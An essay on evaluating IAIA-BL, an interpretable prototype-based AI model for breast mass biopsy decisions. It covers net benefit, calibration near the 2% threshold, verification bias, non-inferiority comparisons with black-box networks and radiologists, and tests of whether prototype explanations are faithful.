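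An aid could therefore do harm among the lesions that radiologists biopsy today and still be useful in a group with fewer cancers. The adjustment assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the proportion of cancers changes. They may not, because readers who know that half of the cases are cancers may recommend biopsies more readily.

### The cost of reading time

Looking at similar cases takes doctors time, which net benefit as defined so far doesn't count. Vickers and colleagues account for this kind of burden by subtracting a "test harm" from the net benefit. To estimate it, researchers ask doctors for the largest number of tests they would do to find one case, assuming the test were perfect. A doctor who would accept about 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one high-grade prostate cancer puts the harm of a scan at 1/30, or 0.033.

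In the worked example with one missed cancer, the gain is only 0.00104. Opening the explanation for all 1,000 lesions is worthwhile only if radiologists would accept opening at least 960 explanations for each additional cancer found. At an assumed 30 seconds each, 960 explanations take eight hours to read. A clinic could reduce this time by showing explanations only for lesions with low estimated risk, since a few similar cases are unlikely to bring a 60% risk below 2%.

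Researchers should record reading time for each case and compare it with the time readers take when they see the AI's advice without an explanation. A short reading time isn't always good, because the reader may have ignored the comparison cases.

### Calibration and why it is hard to measure near 2%

A reader is well calibrated if, among the masses she gives a 10% chance of cancer, about 10% turn out to be cancer. Calibration matters most near the biopsy threshold. If she gives masses a 1% chance when the true figure is 4%, she won't biopsy some that are cancer.

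Researchers can check this with a reliability plot, also called a calibration plot. They group the masses by the reader's estimate, then plot each group's average estimate on the horizontal axis and the share that was malignant on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points above it mean the reader underestimated the risk. A group that runs from 0% to 10% mixes masses from both sides of the biopsy threshold, so wide groups can hide errors that affect the biopsy decision. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a smoothed curve with confidence intervals.

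The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of cancer and the outcome, where a cancer counts as 1 and a benign mass as 0. If a reader estimates an 80% chance for a cancer and 10% for a benign mass, her score is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Close to the threshold, the Brier score weights the two errors in the right proportion. Lowering an estimate from 3% to 1% reduces the squared error by 0.0008 if the mass is benign and increases it by 0.0392, 49 times as much, if the mass is a cancer. But changes to higher estimates easily outweigh these. Lowering the estimate for a benign mass from 50% to 40% reduces the squared error by 0.09, over 100 times as much as lowering it from 3% to 1%, even though the woman has a biopsy either way. A better Brier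 score is therefore weak evidence of better biopsy decisions.

Readers also need practice with the probability scale. Barnett and colleagues asked radiologists to estimate each mass's probability of malignancy, but they point out that radiologists normally only recommend for or against a biopsy.

Even with careful readers, estimates near 2% are hard to check because so few of the masses are malignant. Suppose a reader gives each of 200 masses about a 2% chance of malignancy, and 4 turn out to be malignant. The observed rate matches her estimate, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If none of the 200 were malignant, the interval would still reach 1.8%.

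Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. Among masses with a 2% risk, finding 100 cancers would take about 5,000 masses. Extra readers don't solve the problem, because ten readers who rate the same 200 masses produce 2,000 estimates but still see only four cancers. A reader study can reveal gross miscalibration, such as a 15% cancer rate among masses rated 2%, but it can't confirm that the cancer rate among those masses is 2%.

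Net benefit has the same weakness. In the worked example, readers decided against biopsy for 101 lesions they would previously have biopsied, and one of these was a cancer. The confidence interval for the proportion that were cancers runs from almost zero to about 5%, well above the break-even point of 2%.

### Lesions that nobody biopsied

Barnett and colleagues report that pathology established whether each mass in the Duke dataset was malignant. A mass that was never biopsied has no pathology result, so it can't appear in such a dataset. This leads to verification bias, which arises when the decision under study also determines who gets the definitive test.

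With a dataset of this kind, researchers can count the benign biopsies that an aid would have spared and the cancers it would have caused readers to miss, but not the cancers that radiologists missed and the aid would have caught. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 biopsied lesions in the worked example, radiologists had sent another 1,000 to follow-up, and 10 of those were cancers. Their true sensitivity would be 300/310, or 97%, but it would appear to be 100% in the dataset. If the aid led them to biopsy 100 of the follow-up lesions and 8 were cancers, the gain would be 8 − 92/49, or about six cancers. The dataset would not show this gain, even though it is six times the gain from sparing 100 biopsies and missing one cancer.

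Readers' measured specificity will also be lower than in practice, because all the benign masses in the dataset looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

To study omitted biopsies, researchers need to include lesions that radiologists did not biopsy and follow them over time. Women in category 3 already have follow-up imaging for two years, so a mass that stays stable throughout can count as benign. Follow-up is less certain than pathology because some women drop out, and if a cancer appears after 18 months, researchers may not be able to tell whether it was recognisable at the start.

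The problem gets worse once a clinic adopts the tool, because its advice then influences who gets a biopsy. If the tool wrongly reassures radiologists about one type of cancer, the missed cases won't appear in the pathology records until they are found some other way. Meanwhile, the share of biopsies that find cancer may even rise.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that guides treatment can also harm patients while showing good discrimination or calibration after deployment. This can happen when its predictions affect treatment in ways that help those predictions come true. The researchers argue that a model should be judged by its effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes. For a biopsy aid, this would mean following up the women who didn't have a biopsy as carefully as those who did.

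## Test the model alone against an unexplained model and against radiologists

Researchers disagree about whether a medical AI system has to be interpretable or only accurate. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, one of IAIA-BL's developers, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes, which are models whose reasoning people can't follow. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. One of her reasons is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

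In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) gives more weight to verified performance. He describes a demanding standard of explanation, which requires the system or the expert relying on it to show how a decision rests on causal relationships in the field. Medicine often can't meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that current explanation methods can't tell a clinician whether a particular prediction is right, and that thorough validation is a more direct route to safety.

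According to *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, the most powerful techniques often gain accuracy but leave us less able to see what the machine has learned. Rudin denies that greater accuracy requires this loss. Directly comparing an interpretable model with an unexplained one can settle this empirical part of the dispute, but only for one task at a time.

The two sides also differ on how far to trust good test results. Barnett and colleagues' first model had high validation accuracy even though it was matching healthy tissue, and they found the fault by looking at its explanations. A defender of validation can reply that the test was too easy, because images from one hospital share the same accidental cues, and that a test at a second hospital might have exposed the fault too.

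A model's advice helps patients only through what clinicians do with it. A less accurate model could help patients more if radiologists can tell when to follow it. But *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (London) notes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods. Radiologists who can inspect a model's reasoning may therefore overrule it when it is right. Testing the model alone can't show which effect is larger, but it does measure the loss in accuracy that the explanation has to make up for.

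### Choosing a fair baseline

In a fair comparison, researchers train both models on the same images and test them on the same patients. They should split the data by patient, because two views of one breast look alike, and a model trained on one view has an unfair advantage when tested on the other. Barnett and colleagues kept their test patients out of the other sets.

Both models also need the same crops, because cropping can change the AUC by more than most models differ from each other. In a preliminary experiment on public mammograms, Barnett and colleagues got an AUC of 0.64 for recognising spiculated margins when they cropped tightly around the mass, and 0.80 when they left another 100 pixels on each side.

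The choice of black box depends on the question. Researchers need a matched baseline, a black box with the same image filters and training data, to measure how the prototypes affect performance. Barnett and colleagues used VGG-16, the network that also supplies IAIA-BL's filters. If the question is what a hospital would give up by choosing the interpretable model, researchers need the best black box available, trained on all the data it can use. These two black boxes can differ a lot. IAIA-BL's developers left out the 579 masses with obscured margins, and the matched baseline trained without them too. A network that predicts malignancy directly doesn't need a margin type, so it could have learned from all 1,136 images.

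Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as their own model. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that compares ProtoPNet with a standard network on breast masses, tuned the standard network independently.

 

Barnett and colleagues trained VGG-16, the black box, for 250 rounds and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test images, which favoured the black box. Researchers should use separate validation images to choose which version to keep. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found a bug in the original VGG-16 baseline and retrained it.

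The comparison should also include a much simpler program. In 2000, Carey Floyd, Joseph Lo and Georgia Tourassi published a case-based algorithm for breast biopsy decisions. It took the findings a radiologist had recorded from the mammogram, looked up earlier cases with similar findings, and reported what fraction had been malignant. If a lookup like this does as well as a deep network, the network saves the radiologist the work of entering findings but adds no accuracy. This is a real possibility, since Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have used BI-RADS features to predict malignancy better than IAIA-BL did, although in different populations.

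### Setting a non-inferiority margin

A small test rarely finds a significant difference between two models, so the lack of one doesn't show that they are equally good. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the interpretable model is not unacceptably worse than the black box. Before seeing any results, researchers choose a margin δ, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept in return for the explanation. They then calculate D, the interpretable model's AUC minus the black box's, with a 95% confidence interval. They can call the interpretable model non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above −δ.

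If the margin is 0.05, a model that scored slightly worse than the black box, with a D of −0.01 and an interval from −0.04 to 0.02, passes because the whole interval is above −0.05. A D of +0.01 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.09 fails, even though the model scored slightly better, because the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.05.

The confidence interval has to be for the difference in AUC, because two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. This happened with Mirai, a black-box network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years, and AsymMirai, a simplified version that several of IAIA-BL's developers helped build. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's image filters but replaces its later stages with a comparison of the left and right breasts. On mammograms from 16,314 patients at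 Emory University, AsymMirai had a one-year AUC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.85), against 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) for Mirai. The difference was significant (P = 0.002) despite the overlap because both models scored the same women and so shared much of the uncertainty. With a margin of 0.05, AsymMirai would fail because its estimated loss in AUC already equals the margin.

Researchers can also explain a black-box model without changing it. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) searches Mirai for imaging patterns that recur across many women and tests how each pattern relates to the predicted risk. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the explanation is post-hoc, so researchers have to check whether it reflects how the model makes its predictions.

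The margin should reflect the biopsy decision, but an AUC difference of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of missed cancers. If 300 of 1,000 lesions are cancers, losing one percentage point of sensitivity means missing three more cancers. At the 2% threshold, a model would have to avoid 147 more benign biopsies to offset them, a gain of 21 percentage points in specificity. The comparison therefore needs a second margin, much tighter than the one for AUC, for net benefit or for sensitivity at the biopsy threshold.

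### IAIA-BL on its home data

Barnett and colleagues report these AUCs on the Duke test images, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | IAIA-BL | VGG-16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (78 images) | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | – |
| Malignancy (75 images) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

They conclude that interpretable models of the mass margin can have "equal or higher performance" than their uninterpretable counterparts. For margin type, the figures are compatible with that claim but too imprecise to establish it. The table gives an interval for each model but not for the difference between them. Both models were tested on the same images, so we can assume a correlation of 0.5 between their AUC estimates. The interval for the difference then runs from about −0.04 to +0.05, and the interpretable model would just pass a test with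 a non-inferiority margin of 0.05. With no correlation, the lower end would be about −0.06 and the model would fail.

The claim doesn't extend to malignancy, which matters more for the biopsy decision. IAIA-BL scored 0.03 lower than VGG-16 on malignancy, and the same rough calculation gives an interval from −0.12 to +0.06. Barnett and colleagues point out that the black box may use confounding information such as breast density, whereas IAIA-BL uses only its margin scores. Some of the gap may therefore come from information that a radiologist already has, but some may come from real evidence of cancer that three margin scores can't capture, such as the shape of the mass.

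A larger test could settle this. If the two models were equally accurate, researchers would need roughly 460 images for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05, and nearly 1,300 with a margin of 0.03. These estimates treat every image as independent. The 78 Duke images came from 49 women, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, and a new study should base its sample size on the number of patients rather than images.

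Barnett and colleagues also compare the model's agreement with a radiologist to radiologists' agreement with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 between IAIA-BL and the radiologist who had labelled the margins. In earlier studies, kappa between radiologists ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The comparison favours the model, because it learned from that radiologist's labels and could pick up personal habits. VGG-16, which had the same advantage, also scored 0.74.

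All of these results cover only the 45% of images with a margin type that IAIA-BL can classify. Giving no advice on obscured masses is reasonable, but the evaluation should then count them as cases without advice. If the model prevented 10% of benign biopsies among the masses it can classify, and those it cannot classify went to biopsy as usual, it would prevent only about 4.5% of benign biopsies overall, assuming a similar share of benign masses in both groups.

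### The same models at other sites

Moffett and colleagues tested the original IAIA-BL on 104 mammograms from 58 women at Emory University and on 425 mammograms from 207 women, supplied by iCAD, which sells mammography software. The patients were new to the model, but four of the seven researchers had helped develop it, and one of them receives royalties from iCAD.

Margin classification got much worse for every model. At Emory, IAIA-BL's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63 and VGG-16's from 0.95 to 0.68. For indistinct margins, IAIA-BL scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The stored cases explain the predicted margin type, so radiologists at Emory would often have seen a clear explanation of a wrong answer.

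The labels may account for some of the fall. One radiologist labelled all the Duke margins, while several radiologists at Emory recorded theirs during routine work. Moffett and colleagues therefore consider the malignancy results more reliable, since those rest on pathology. For malignancy, the AUC at Emory fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for IAIA-BL, from 0.88 to 0.80 for VGG-16 and from 0.88 to 0.69 for ProtoPNet. (One passage gives IAIA-BL's Emory result as 0.84, with the same interval as at Duke, which is probably a copying error.)

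Moffett and colleagues stress that each model's confidence intervals at the two hospitals overlap. As with AsymMirai, overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and their counts of individual decisions reveal more. For each model, they chose the highest cutoff that missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke, then applied it at Emory. The last column below subtracts 1/49 of a cancer for each benign image flagged, following the 2% threshold:

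| At Emory | Malignant images flagged (of 27) | Benign images flagged (of 76) | Cancers found, less the cost of benign biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every image | 27 | 76 | 25.4 |
| VGG-16 | 26 | 43 | 25.1 |
| IAIA-BL | 26 | 65 | 24.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 22 | 41 | 21.2 |

IAIA-BL and VGG-16 caught the same number of cancers, but IAIA-BL flagged 22 more benign images. Neither did better than biopsying every mass. VGG-16 needed to avoid 49 benign biopsies to make up for the one cancer it missed, but it avoided only 33, and IAIA-BL also missed one cancer and avoided fewer. That result depends on a single malignant image, so it doesn't reliably show which model is better. It does show that an AUC of 0.80 doesn't guarantee a useful biopsy aid.

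IAIA-BL's cutoff was a score of 0.03. At Duke, 30 test images scored below it, and 6 of them were malignant. A radiologist who read the score as a probability would expect fewer than one cancer among those 30. Low scores near the biopsy threshold therefore didn't reliably indicate a low risk of cancer, even on data from the institution where the model was developed.

The iCAD images can't show whether IAIA-BL separates malignant from benign masses better than VGG-16, because all but 2 of the 449 masses were malignant. IAIA-BL flagged 398 of the 447 cancers and VGG-16 flagged 312, but a model that flagged everything would have caught all 447. At both hospitals, IAIA-BL also flagged far more benign images than VGG-16 did.

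Moffett and colleagues attribute the losses to differences between the sites. The Duke test images came mostly from GE machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines. The Emory patients were younger, and the radiologists there drew looser boxes around the lesions. The few hundred training images also probably lacked some of the forms that benign and malignant masses take. Anyone running an external test should record these details for each site, because a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without them.

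Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. IAIA-BL lost accuracy despite its readable reasoning, and it took an external test to discover the loss, as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would expect. But the model's matches still fell on the lesion at both sites, so Moffett and colleagues could rule out reliance on background tissue as an explanation. They could not have ruled it out as confidently for VGG-16.

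### Larger comparisons and newer baselines

Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, compared three prototype networks with three black boxes on three public collections of whole mammograms. All the prototype networks used filters from ConvNeXt, which also served as one of the black boxes, so the comparison comes close to isolating the cost of the prototypes. The AUCs are averages over three training runs:

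| Collection | ConvNeXt | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| VinDr-Mammo | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CMMD | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

ProtoPNet scored 0.01 to 0.04 below the black box, and PIP-Net, which uses far fewer prototypes, scored 0.03 to 0.05 below it. BRAIxProtoPNet++ came closest to the black box and beat it on CMMD. It learns partly from a second network that looks at the whole image, so some of its accuracy comes from a model that people can't interpret. Pathak and colleagues also did most of their tuning on CMMD, and repeated runs of the same model typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02.

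These results suggest that interpretable models lose little accuracy on mammograms and that better design can reduce the loss. They fit Rudin's position better than the view that interpretability must greatly reduce accuracy. They are weaker evidence about biopsies. The VinDr labels are BI-RADS categories, so a high score means agreement with radiologists' assessments, which may be wrong. Classifying whole mammograms also requires the model to find the lesion, which a biopsy aid can leave to the radiologist.

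*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) presents VersaMammo, a newer kind of black box called a foundation model, which researchers train on a large general collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. Its average AUC was 0.83 across 60 internal experiments, which included predicting pathology results and dividing BI-RADS category 4 into its subcategories. That average isn't comparable to IAIA-BL's 0.84 because the tasks and patients differ. A fair test would run both models on the same biopsied masses. None of the comparisons described here includes a foundation model, so the evidence for a small loss of accuracy from interpretability applies only to older and smaller black boxes.

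### Comparing the model with radiologists

The radiologists in the Duke comparison had an AUC of 0.91 for malignancy, 0.07 above IAIA-BL's. Barnett and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as performing comparably with radiologists. A rough interval for the difference (model minus radiologists), calculated as before, runs from −0.16 to +0.02, so the model could perform as well as the radiologists or much worse.

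The conditions were also unusual. The radiologists had more information than the model, which should have helped them, but they worked on consumer-grade monitors and had little practice in estimating probabilities. They were specialists at a leading hospital, and Barnett and colleagues suggest that community radiologists who read mammograms only occasionally might benefit more from the system.

A better comparison would use medical-grade monitors and include radiologists from the kind of clinic that would use the tool. Researchers should report each radiologist's results separately, since an average can hide one who misses many cancers.

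A model can be less accurate than radiologists and still help them if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist would leave 5 of 100 cancers without a biopsy, and the model scores 10 of the 100 below the threshold. If the radiologist's 5 are among the model's 10, the model can't help her find any of them, but if the two groups don't overlap, the model has flagged all 5. Her AUC and the model's are the same in both situations, so researchers need to publish the results case by case.

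## Test the explanation before showing it to clinicians

A prototype network can reach a good AUC with comparison cases that would mislead a radiologist. Developers can find many such faults before a reader study, using test images, software and a few hours of a radiologist's time. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties and suggest tests of each for networks like ProtoPNet:

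| Property | Question | Main way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match the model's computation? | Altered or artificial images |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Users predict the output |
| Consistency | Does a retrained model give the same explanation? | Retraining |
| Continuity | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Slightly altered images |
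| Contrastivity | Does it separate this output from the alternatives? | Comparing prototypes across classes |
| Covariate complexity | Does each prototype stand for one recognisable thing? | Annotated images, users |
| Compactness | How large is the explanation? | Counting prototypes and duplicates |
| Composition | Does the layout work? | Users |
| Confidence | Are the stated probabilities reliable? | Test images |
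| Context | Is it relevant to the user's task? | Users |
| Coherence | Does it agree with expert knowledge? | Annotated images, users |
| Controllability | Can the user question or correct it? | Trying the interface |

A system can pass every test that doesn't involve clinicians and still not improve biopsy decisions. Failing a test is more informative, because developers can fix the fault before it makes the results of a reader study harder to interpret.

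### Whether the score comes from the cases on the screen

Barnett and colleagues say that IAIA-BL's explanations are "guaranteed to match model reasoning". This is true of the arithmetic, and an engineer can confirm that the software displays the right similarities by recomputing the margin score from them.

This check also shows what the screen leaves out. In the earlier example with three prototypes, the circumscribed score of 1.49 was 2.40 − 0.69 − 0.22. A screen that showed only the best match would display the 2.40 points of support and omit the 0.91 points of evidence against it. IAIA-BL has eleven prototypes, so a screen that shows two of them should also give the combined contribution of the other nine.

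IAIA-BL compares lists of 512 numbers that nobody can read and shows the radiologist image patches instead. Nauta and Seifert agree that the reasoning of prototype networks is correct by design, but they say this does not cover the conversion of numbers into pictures. The highlight may mark the wrong place, or it may mark the right place without revealing which feature there produced the match.

The similar cases that retrieval systems show are even less faithful as explanations of any AI score shown beside them, because the score is calculated without them. Developers shouldn't present these cases as reasons for the score.

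### Activation precision

*Beyond the black box* (Ciardiello, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) reviews explainable AI in mammography, including evaluation metrics. Localisation is the easiest property to measure because it requires only images on which a radiologist has marked the relevant area. A good result shows only that the highlights fall in the right place, so developers shouldn't treat it as a measure of the whole explanation.

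Barnett and colleagues measure localisation with activation precision. They enlarge a prototype's similarity map to the size of the image, keep the 5% of pixels with the highest values, and calculate:

Activation precision = highlighted pixels inside the marked area / all highlighted pixels

They then average the result over images and prototypes, using only prototypes that match the image's margin type. At lesion scale, the marked area is the box around the mass. At fine scale, it is the part of the margin the radiologist marked as relevant.

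In an image of 10 by 10 pixels, the box might cover 40 pixels and the relevant margin 12. The five most activated pixels make up the top 5%. If two of them lie on the margin, two elsewhere in the box and one in healthy tissue, activation precision is 4/5 = 0.80 at lesion scale and 2/5 = 0.40 at fine scale. Only two of the 12 margin pixels are in the top 5%, but the measure doesn't penalise this. Barnett and colleagues chose such a measure because a prototype may respond to a feature found on only part of the margin.

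They compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, applied to the black box VGG-16 (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Lesion scale | Fine scale |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) | 0.41 (0.39–0.45) |
| ProtoPNet | 0.51 (0.34–0.68) | 0.24 (0.17–0.31) |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.45 (0.37–0.54) | 0.21 (0.05–0.43) |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 (0.44–0.61) | 0.24 (0.08–0.45) |

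IAIA-BL is clearly better than heatmaps at lesion scale, but its advantage at fine scale is less certain. A rough interval for the fine-scale difference from Grad-CAM++ runs from about zero to 0.35.

A value of 0.41 means that, on average, 41% of the highlighted pixels lay on the part of the margin the radiologist considered relevant. The rest lay elsewhere, mostly inside the box. The value does not mean that 41% of explanations are right, or that 41% of the evidence for a prediction came from the margin.

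Some of the shortfall probably comes from the coarse grid. Each of the 14 by 14 cells covers 16 by 16 pixels of the input image. If the radiologist's marking were a band 8 pixels wide, only about half the pixels in a highlight made of whole cells could fall on the band, even if the model had chosen the right cells. Yang and colleagues developed finer prototypes that address this problem. In their tests, prototypes at the second-finest of four scales picked out the most specific parts of the margin, while those at the coarsest scale covered large areas of the image.

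To interpret a value like 0.41, an evaluator also needs to know the expected score for random highlighting, which is the share of the image inside the marked area. In the 10 by 10 example, that is 0.40 at lesion scale and 0.12 at fine scale. A second baseline should highlight the centre of every crop, because crops are drawn around the mass and their centres usually fall on it.

The comparison also favours IAIA-BL because its training penalised similarity outside areas of this kind, while VGG-16's did not. The high lesion-scale value therefore shows that the fine-annotation loss worked as intended. Showing that the model's highlights agree with radiologists in general would require annotations from someone whose markings were not used in training.

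Activation precision can also miss the errors that matter most. In the example where IAIA-BL classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, it highlighted the smooth edge at the top. The misleading match came from circumscribed prototypes, which activation precision ignores when the mass is spiculated. Developers should calculate the measure separately for the prototypes the radiologist would see, especially when the prediction is wrong.

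### Sanity checks for heatmaps

Heatmaps of this kind need a more basic test, because they are post-hoc explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the heatmap again. A heatmap that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test because their heatmaps mostly traced edges in the image, whatever the weights were.

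Grad-CAM passed, yet over half of the pixels it highlighted on the mammograms lay outside the box around the mass. Barnett and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 used information from outside the lesion. They may be right, but they also note that a post-hoc heatmap may not match how the model makes decisions. The poor localisation could come from the model or from the heatmap, and we can't tell which from activation precision.

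Randomising the weights detects only gross failures, because a heatmap of random noise would pass if it changed every time. Later tests alter the image as well as the network. In a deletion test, researchers remove the most important pixels step by step and check that the score falls faster than when they remove pixels at random. In an addition test, they start with an empty or random image and put the important pixels back first.

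Developers of prototype networks can use all of these tests. For example, if IAIA-BL still highlighted the rim of the mass after its weights were scrambled, some of its 0.94 score would reflect the contrast of the image rather than anything the model learned.

### Whether the highlighted patch drives the score

In a deep network, a prototype's score usually depends on much more than the patch highlighted on the screen, because each layer of filters combines information from neighbouring cells. With the VGG-16 layers that IAIA-BL uses, a cell that covers 16 by 16 pixels can draw on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Pixels near the middle of that area usually count most, but the values the network computes for a patch of margin may still reflect tissue far away from it.

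Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this effect on photographs of birds. For each photograph, they drew a box around the region highlighted for the best-matching prototype, then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's similarity score. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, no such change would exist.

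They report how far the score fell as a share of its original value, so a drop from 4 to 3 counts as 25%. They also report how much the highlighted box moved, as 1 minus the area shared by the old and new boxes divided by the total area they cover. The table gives results for ProtoPNet with two sets of image filters, before and after a repair:

| ProtoPNet version | Fall in similarity | Box shift | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
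|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-34, repaired | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| VGG-16 | 7.0% | 17.9% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| VGG-16, repaired | 3.0% | 13.2% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

To repair the fault, the researchers have the network process each image twice during training, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalize any change in the similarity map. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%, but the repaired networks were at least as accurate on the original images. This supports the defenders of prototype networks, since the fault is not inherent in the approach.

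The VGG-16 rows are more relevant to IAIA-BL, although IAIA-BL uses a finer grid and averages nine patches instead of taking the best one. An evaluator would have to leave all nine patches unaltered and change the rest of the image. The search also finds the worst possible change, which is unlikely to appear in a real mammogram, so the results show how much the surroundings could matter rather than how much they usually do.

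A perfect result may not be desirable on mammograms. Radiologists call a margin indistinct because of how the mass blends into the tissue around it, so a good model has to use some of that tissue. The test should measure the influence of pixels just outside the highlight separately from that of pixels in distant parts of the crop, where influence is harder to justify.

A deletion test is simpler. Suppose a new mass has a similarity of 2.0 to a spiculated prototype. If covering the highlighted patch lowers this to 0.5, and covering a random patch of the same size lowers it only to 1.9, the highlighted patch matters to the similarity score. Nauta and Seifert warn that a feature may occur more than once. For example, a car still has three visible tyres after one is covered. A mass can also have several spicules, so the test should cover every patch that closely matches the prototype.

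Deletion tests have two known weaknesses. An image with a hole in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the shape of the hole can reveal what was removed. For example, a star-shaped cover over a spiculated mass still looks spiculated. Covering the region with a rectangle of healthy tissue from the same breast would reduce both problems.

In the deletion tests that Nauta and Seifert review, ProtoPNet's similarity scores fell as researchers removed the highlighted pixels. The scores fell faster when the highlights came from Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces the score back through the network to individual pixels. ProtoPNet's usual highlights are therefore roughly accurate, and developers can make them more precise without changing the model's predictions.

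### Whether the model's similarity matches a radiologist's

A highlight can be in the right place and still mislead the viewer about why the network found a match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They used bird photographs to test whether patches the network scores as similar look similar to people, and whether patches that look similar to people are scored as similar by the network.

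In the first experiment, the researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, to try to make a prototype of a bird's head match another part of the picture, such as the stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a success if at least one of the five moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93% with another.

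Training on deliberately disturbed images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%, which would be unacceptable in a biopsy aid. Nobody is likely to add such noise to a mammogram on purpose, so this experiment matters mainly because it shows that the network's measure of similarity can differ from human judgment.

The second experiment is closer to hospital conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. Such differences might arise when images come from different sources, and people can hardly see them. When the researchers tested the networks on uncompressed photographs, similarity scores dropped sharply, and the VGG-19 version's accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. It had learned to recognise some species partly by the traces of compression, even though its explanations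 had shown plausible-looking parts of birds.

The same could happen if most of a hospital's spiculated cancers were imaged on one type of X-ray machine. The model could match the machine's image texture along the margin, and activation precision would not reveal the fault because the highlight would still fall on the margin, as it should. Moffett and colleagues found that IAIA-BL's matches stayed on the lesion at other hospitals, which rules out reliance on background tissue but not on texture within the lesion.

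If developers can name a nuisance in advance, a simple repair is to vary it at random during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, the VGG-19 version reached about 75% accuracy with compression and 76% without. Its similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely. Accuracy on compressed images fell from 81% to 75%, but part of the 81% came from a clue unrelated to the birds, so not all of the drop is a real loss.

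Before a reader study, developers should alter the test mammograms in ways a radiologist would consider irrelevant, such as compressing the image file, shifting the brightness slightly or cropping a little more loosely. They should then record how often the best-matching prototype changes and how often the estimated risk crosses the 2% threshold. Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee that the explanation is stable. Nauta and Seifert cite one test in which ProtoPNet's accuracy fell only slightly under large changes in brightness, contrast and perspective. In another test they cite, cropping or rotating a photograph made it match different prototypes, some from the wrong species.

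Stability doesn't show that radiologists would agree with the model's matches, so researchers have to ask them. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, developed three measures of how well people can interpret prototypes and tested several networks with online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For mammograms the judges have to be radiologists, but the task can be short. Each radiologist sees a new mass beside two stored patches, one the model scores as similar and one it doesn't, and picks the better match without knowing the model's choice.

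A radiologist who guessed would agree with the model half the time. If a radiologist agreed on 65 of 100 masses from different patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 74%, which is better than chance but far from perfect. The rate at which two radiologists agree with each other sets a realistic upper limit. If they agreed on only 70 of the 100 masses, the model would agree with a radiologist nearly as often as a colleague would.

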